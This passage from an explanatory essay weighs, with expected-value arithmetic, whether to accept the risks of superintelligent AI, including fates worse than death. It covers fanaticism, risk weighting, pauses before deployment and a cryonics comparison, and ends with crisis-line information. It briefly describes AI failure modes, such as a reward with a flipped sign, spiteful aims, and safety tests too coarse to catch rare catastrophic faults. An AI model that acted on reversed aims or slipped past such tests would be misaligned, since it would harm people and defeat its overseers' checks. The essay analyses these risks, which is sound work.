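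A limit on badness can also make people surprisingly reckless. If each bad year cancels out 100 good ones, someone would reach the limit of −1.4 million after 14,000 bad years. A captive facing 14,000 years would then accept a 99.9% chance of 14 million years in exchange for a 0.1% chance of immediate release, because the longer sentence would count as no worse.

### Giving the worst case more weight

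The philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) offers an account of caution that doesn't depend on a flattening curve like the one in Bostrom's model. Buchak leaves the values alone and changes how much weight the person gives to probabilities. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For the AI gamble, this gives

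−D + r(1 − s) × D + r(1 − d − s) × 1,400.

If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which doubles the weight on the fate worse than death to about 1 in 15,000 and lowers the weight on success from 80% to 64%. The gamble in the example is then worth about −92,400 good life-years, roughly twice as bad as before.

Risk weighting therefore doesn't stop tiny probabilities from deciding the matter for a cautious person. An adventurous person could use the square root of p, which halves the weight on the fate worse than death, but they should still decline the gamble in the example. Beckstead and Thomas show that this kind of weighting doesn't prevent fanaticism unless utility is also bounded. However little weight the worst fate receives, a large enough D makes up for it.

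### Why every way out has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas argue that the problem does not depend on any particular rule. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. The next ticket is worth 100 years and is 99.9% as likely to work as the one before, and the offers continue in this way. Each exchange looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket for a number of years written as a 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, but the chance that it works is less than one in a billion trillion, and they die that night.

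The person could respond to this result in three ways. They could refuse one of the exchanges, although it multiplies the prize by ten at almost no extra risk. They could accept that near-certain death was the right choice. Or they could deny that the last ticket must be better than the first if each ticket is better than the one before.

The story also works in reverse. It starts with one year of certain suffering, and each step multiplies the length by ten and reduces the probability by 0.1%. Each step seems to make things worse, so the last prospect should be the worst, even though it almost certainly involves no suffering. Anyone who still prefers it to the certain year has to identify a step that made things better.

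Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) concludes that accepting fanaticism is the least bad option, and that people's dislike of it is poor evidence against it because they handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as with 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

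Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. This objection is serious in ethics, where the welfare of ancient Egyptians counts toward the total, but weaker for self-interest, because a person's own welfare doesn't include theirs. Wilkinson uses examples with many separate lives because some people think the value of a single life is bounded.

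Fanatics also face problems. Kosonen describes a series of offers in which a fanatic pays to keep something they could have kept for free, and calls the debate inconclusive. A person considering the AI gamble therefore has no agreed rule for whether to dismiss small probabilities or act on them.

### Whether extremely good outcomes cancel the bad ones

Advanced AI could also turn out far better than expected. Suppose there is a 1 in 30,000 chance that a success is worth 1.4 billion good life-years. This adds almost exactly what the fate worse than death takes away, and the gamble is again worth about 1,120. If g is the probability of the extremely good outcome and G is its value, the two extremes cancel when

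g × G = s × D.

The gamble's value depends heavily on how likely the extremely good outcome is relative to the bad one. If it were twice as likely, the gamble would be worth about 47,800 good life-years, and if it were half as likely, about −22,200. The ordinary stakes of 40 and 1,400 years hardly affect either figure.

There is some reason to expect the good extreme to be more likely, since developers are trying to benefit people and an extremely bad fate requires a very particular failure. Even a success that isn't a rare extreme might be much better than 1,400 ordinary years. If successes were worth about 58,400 good life-years on average, or 42 times as much, the person in the example should accept the gamble. Shulman's suggestion that pleasure could be as intense as pain would allow successes to be worth much more than that.

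An equal chance of the best possible life doesn't cancel out the chance of the worst fate if suffering can be more bad than happiness can be good. If the best possible life were worth only 14 million good life-years, it would have to be 100 times as likely as the worst fate to offset it, which is a probability of about 1 in 300. For someone who believes that nothing compensates for the worst suffering, no probability would be high enough.

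It also fails for people who are cautious in Buchak's sense. With r(p) = p², a 1 in 30,000 chance of the best outcome gets a weight of 1 in 900 million. That chance therefore adds less than two good life-years, while the equally likely worst outcome subtracts about 93,000.

Finally, the expected value of taking the risk may be undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the "Pasadena game", in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n flips, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. Multiplying each result by its probability gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, and adding these numbers in a different order can produce any total. Someone who imagines ever better heavens and ever worse hells, with ever smaller probabilities, could face the same problem and would then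 have no basis for claiming that the two sides cancel.

### Known mechanisms and mere ignorance

The symmetry reply works best against stories with no evidence behind them. If toothpaste could lead to hell in some undiscovered way, it could also prevent hell in some undiscovered way, and nobody has a reason to think either more likely.

A bug that reverses an AI's aims is different, because OpenAI's researchers have seen one and know how it happened. People can raise or lower their estimate of its probability when they learn how carefully developers check for such errors. No similar discovery could change an estimate based only on the thought that anything is possible.

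Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* relies on this difference. A ticket in a billion-ticket lottery has a known, tiny chance of winning, but other tiny probabilities only reflect uncertainty, and the evidence may be too coarse to distinguish them from zero. Rounding those down can be reasonable. In the forum thread about bugs, the participant who estimated the risk at less than one in a million took a similar view. He thought people shouldn't act on such a figure if it came only from discomfort with smaller numbers. He would give similar odds to a mugger's claim to be God, and still wouldn't pay.

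The guess of 1 in 30,000 is in between. The mechanism is real, but the number could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. In the example, the person should accept the gamble only if s is below about 1 in 1.3 million, so a tenfold error wouldn't change the answer.

Pascal's position is much more fragile. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his expected utilities. An error of 1 in 10 quadrillion in his estimate would be enough to reverse his decision, and no one can judge probabilities that precisely.

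The evidence has to support D as well as s. Early in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal says the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100 livres. In the same way, an extremely long fate is less likely than a short one. Kokotajlo's guess covered any catastrophe worse than extinction that a bug might cause. To produce the D in the example, the catastrophe would also have to reach this person, probably as an upload, and continue at the same severity for 14 million years.

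Suppose that only one such catastrophe in 100 did all this, and that the rest had a D of 140,000. The gamble would be worth about 650 good life-years, so the person should accept it under ordinary expected value, without ignoring any probability. If the share were one in ten, the gamble would be worth about −3,550 good life-years.

The answer depends on how quickly the probability of a fate falls as its badness rises. If a fate ten times as bad is 100 times less likely, it adds only a tenth as much to the total expected harm, and still worse fates soon add almost nothing. If it is only half as likely, it adds five times as much, and the total grows without limit if the pattern continues. For a human body, the probability should fall quickly, because keeping someone alive longer takes continued effort. It might fall more slowly for an upload, since a computer left running for a thousand years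 could keep running for a million without anyone making a further decision.

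## Whether declining the gamble avoids such outcomes

A person who declines the AI gamble can still end up in a state worse than death. Story's examples are patients with late-stage Alzheimer's disease or untreatable depression, and prisoners under torture. Hospital patients also rate some effects of severe illness as worse than death. A successful superintelligence might remove many of these dangers by curing dementia and relieving pain.

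### Risks in an ordinary life

These dangers barely change the value of ordinary mortality, because ordinary lives are short. Suppose the person has 40 years left and a 10% chance of spending the last two in a state where each year cancels out one good year. That outcome would be worth 38 good years minus two, or 36, so ordinary mortality is worth 39.6 years on average. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ten years in a brutal prison, with each year cancelling out 100 good ones, would subtract another 0.1 years. Such corrections are tiny compared with a prize of 1,400 years or a D in the thousands.

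The risk of terrible suffering in an ordinary life matters more to someone who believes that nothing can compensate for the worst suffering. This person can't reject the gamble just because s is above zero, since declining it also carries some chance of such suffering. If 1 in 100 people suffered that badly in their final illness, a gamble that usually led to cures and had a 1 in 1,100 chance of a fate worse than death could be the safer course. But the gamble looks worse when duration is taken into account. If the illness lasted a month and the fate 1,400 years, the person would face an average of about seven hours of such suffering in an ordinary life, but more than a year of it from the gamble.

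### Only the difference counts

A risk that is the same on both courses has no effect on which is better. Suppose that d is 50% and D is 14,000, which gives a break-even probability of about 4.3%. If s is 4.4%, the gamble is worth

0.456 × 1,400 − 0.044 × 14,000,

or about 22 good life-years. Ordinary mortality is worth 40, so the person should decline.

Now suppose that declining leaves a 0.2% chance of an equally bad fate from another cause, such as a dictatorship that discovers how to extend life without superintelligence. Declining is then worth 0.998 × 40 − 0.002 × 14,000, or about 12, and the gamble is the better choice even though its own risk hasn't changed. The gamble adds only 4.2 percentage points to the person's risk, just under the break-even figure. Someone who wants to avoid a fate worse than death therefore needs to estimate how likely it is both if they accept and if they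 decline.

### If others build it anyway

The largest risk that remains after declining may be that someone else builds superintelligence. Hardly anyone can choose between having AI now and never having it. A voter, an engineer or an investor can make a particular project slightly more or less likely, and even a government that stops its own companies may not be able to stop those abroad.

The next table continues the same example. Careful developers can either launch now, which is worth 22 good life-years to the person, or stop. If they stop, there is a 50% chance that others launch soon afterwards. The others' system has the same 50% risk of death, but its risk of a fate worse than death may differ.

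| If the careful developers stop | Value of stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else launches | 40 | Stop |
| Others may launch with the same risk (4.4%) | 31 | Stop |
| Others may launch with a slightly higher risk (4.6%) | 16 | Launch |
| Others may launch with half the risk (2.2%) | 201 | Stop |

A bad gamble does not become a good one merely because others might take it. In the second row, stopping still gives the person an even chance of avoiding it. The common argument that someone worse will build superintelligence first holds only if the other developers are more dangerous, as in the third row, and if the careful developers' launch prevents the reckless one. Otherwise the person faces the risks of both launches. This example is close to break-even, so a small difference in risk changes the answer. With a clearly good or clearly bad gamble, the difference would have to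 be larger.

One person usually faces nearly the same risk of a fate worse than death whether or not they support AI. If they campaign for safer AI, most of the benefit goes to billions of other people.

### When delay lowers the risk

Others may eventually build AI anyway, so the realistic choice is often between building it soon and building it later, after more safety work. Delay clearly helps if researchers use the time to make fates worse than death less likely. If they make no progress, delay mostly postpones the same gamble. People who die of ordinary causes in the meantime lose their chance of a very long life.

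The timing of a delay matters too. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, because they can then study that system instead of its predecessors. In his model, a few weeks or months of very rapid progress are followed by about a year of fairly fast progress, and then the pace slows. The best plan in the model is often to pause for some months or a few years just before deployment. In many of his scenarios, it is even better to speed up before the pause, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also thinks a late pause is easier to arrange, since competition makes it hard to change when the technology first becomes available.

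This plan is less reassuring about fates worse than death. It assumes that developers can control the finished system while they study it, and that they look for the right faults. Bostrom models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of catastrophe. A system with a 50% risk fails half of them, which is a clear warning. A system whose only danger was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fate worse than death would fail only 1 test in 1,000, yet for someone with a large D, that risk could still be too high. Developers would need tests for the specific causes of these fates, such as spite or a reward with the wrong sign.

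Bostrom also finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favor an earlier launch. With fast progress, the risk soon becomes acceptable. With slow progress, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. The finding about slow progress can fail once fates worse than death are counted. If the gamble is already worse than ordinary mortality and is hardly improving, a person has no reason to want it sooner. In Bostrom's model, the gamble is that bad only when the risk of death is extremely high.

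Delay can also make things worse. If only the careful developers pause, reckless ones may overtake them. Safety work could also replace lethal AIs with near misses. During the wait, AI short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or swarms of armed drones, or could set off a major war. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in death rates around that time would more likely be a rise than a fall, although even a doubling would shorten the best pause only modestly. A cruel government could also use obedient AI to entrench itself during that time. A pause is therefore most likely to protect people if it covers all the leading developers and they use it to work on these dangers.

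### The parallel with cryonics

Cryonics raises a similar fear, because a person who agrees to preservation might wake in a terrible future. The usual case for it goes back to Robert Ettinger's 1964 book *The Prospect of Immortality*. Ettinger argued that even slender odds of revival are worth having, because frozen people who are unlucky stay dead, as they would have in the grave. Moen (2015), in *The case for cryonics*, argues more cautiously that the technology has a small but real chance of working, which can be enough to make cryonics rational since the alternative is burial or cremation. According to Symons, in *The Ice Age cometh*, Moen thinks revival would require improving existing technologies rather than inventing radically new ones.

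Story objects that this reasoning, like Bostrom's simple model, leaves out fates worse than death. For example, scientists with no concern for a revived person might treat them as a rare source of information about the past. In *Cryonics for all?* (2020), Tena Thau considers whether governments should promote cryonics and regards the possibility that revivers would inflict suffering as the most serious objection.

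It is unclear how many people refuse preservation for this reason. Biostasis' *The case against cryonics*, published on a site that favors cryonics, lists anxiety about the future among the usual reasons for refusing, along with the loss of family and friends. In the *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation*, respondents to a question about what might prevent revival most often chose practical risks. About 48% chose the company going out of business, and 47% chose revival being too expensive. The question did not cover what might happen after revival.

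In one defense of cryonics, Ettinger and a co-author in 1967 compared preservation to rescuing a child, which no parent would refuse to do for fear that the child might grow up unhappy. *Cryonics in the Courtroom* answers that the interests of the person seeking preservation can also count against it. The parent's choice is easy because ordinary unhappiness leaves most lives well worth living, so the example has little bearing on a fate worse than death.

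In *The Ethics of Cryonics* (2018), Minerva compares cryonics with in vitro fertilization, which critics once called unnatural and repugnant but which is now standard medicine in most countries. The comparison is a good answer to people who object only that cryonics is strange. It is a weaker answer to fears about the future, because fertility doctors soon had results to show, while nobody has yet revived a preserved person. Minerva also considers whether revived people might have permanent brain damage or never adapt. In a 2021 entry for the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Minerva accepts that the distant future could be unbearable for someone who lacked the mental or biological tools to live in it.

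A more direct reply is that the future will probably be kinder. *You Only Live Twice* points out that people once accepted slavery and frequent infant deaths, and that they value human life more highly today. Some supporters add that only a rich and advanced society could revive anyone, so most bad futures would leave preserved people frozen and unaware. These are good reasons to think a terrible awakening is unlikely. Still, Story notes that moral progress isn't certain, and that revived people could end up trapped even if their revivers meant well. A society that revived someone would also have a reason for doing so, and, as with an AI that spares people, that person's fate would depend heavily on the reason.

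Story's second objection also applies to the AI gamble. Living in the distant future might change a person's preferences and goals so much that they can't judge beforehand how good that life would be for them, just as someone from 400 BCE could not have judged life in the modern United States. This makes the value of such a life uncertain, but it doesn't suggest that the life is likely to be bad.

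The parallel fails because cryonics endangers only the person who chooses it, while superintelligent AI exposes everyone, including those who opposed it. Someone who fears waking in a bad future can avoid it by refusing cryonics, but one person's refusal offers no such protection from AI. A preserved person has also already died and gives up little beyond the fee, which Story puts at $80,000 or more, whereas a failed AI gamble could take decades of life from people who never agreed to it.

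Cryonics might also let people wait for safer AI without giving up their chance of a very long life. But they would probably wake in a world that already had superintelligence, and they would have had no say in how it turned out.

### Recreating the dead

Some people speculate that a future superintelligence could recreate or simulate people who have died, perhaps from their writings and other records. This would make the two courses less different, because an ordinary death would not keep a person out of the distant future, good or bad. Bostrom remarks that once such exotic possibilities are allowed, a person's expected lifespan might be infinite with or without superintelligence. But nobody has shown that records contain enough information to restore a particular mind, or that the result would be the same person rather than someone similar. Those who could do it might well want to give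 people good lives. The speculation offers no clear reason to prefer either course. Story likewise dismisses, for lack of evidence, the idea that we live in a simulation whose creators plan to punish cryonics users.

### If these ideas are distressing

This comparison is about choices concerning AI, and it gives nobody a reason to end their life. Nobody has measured the probabilities of these outcomes, which may be extremely small. Ending a life would certainly take away all the good futures that person might have had, along with the people and things they care about now. These ideas can be frightening, especially late at night or during a hard time, and frightening outcomes often seem more likely than they are. Anyone who is upset by these ideas, or can't stop thinking about them, should talk to someone they trust or contact a crisis line. People in the United States and Canada can call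 or text 988 at any hour, and people in the UK and Ireland can call Samaritans on 116 123.
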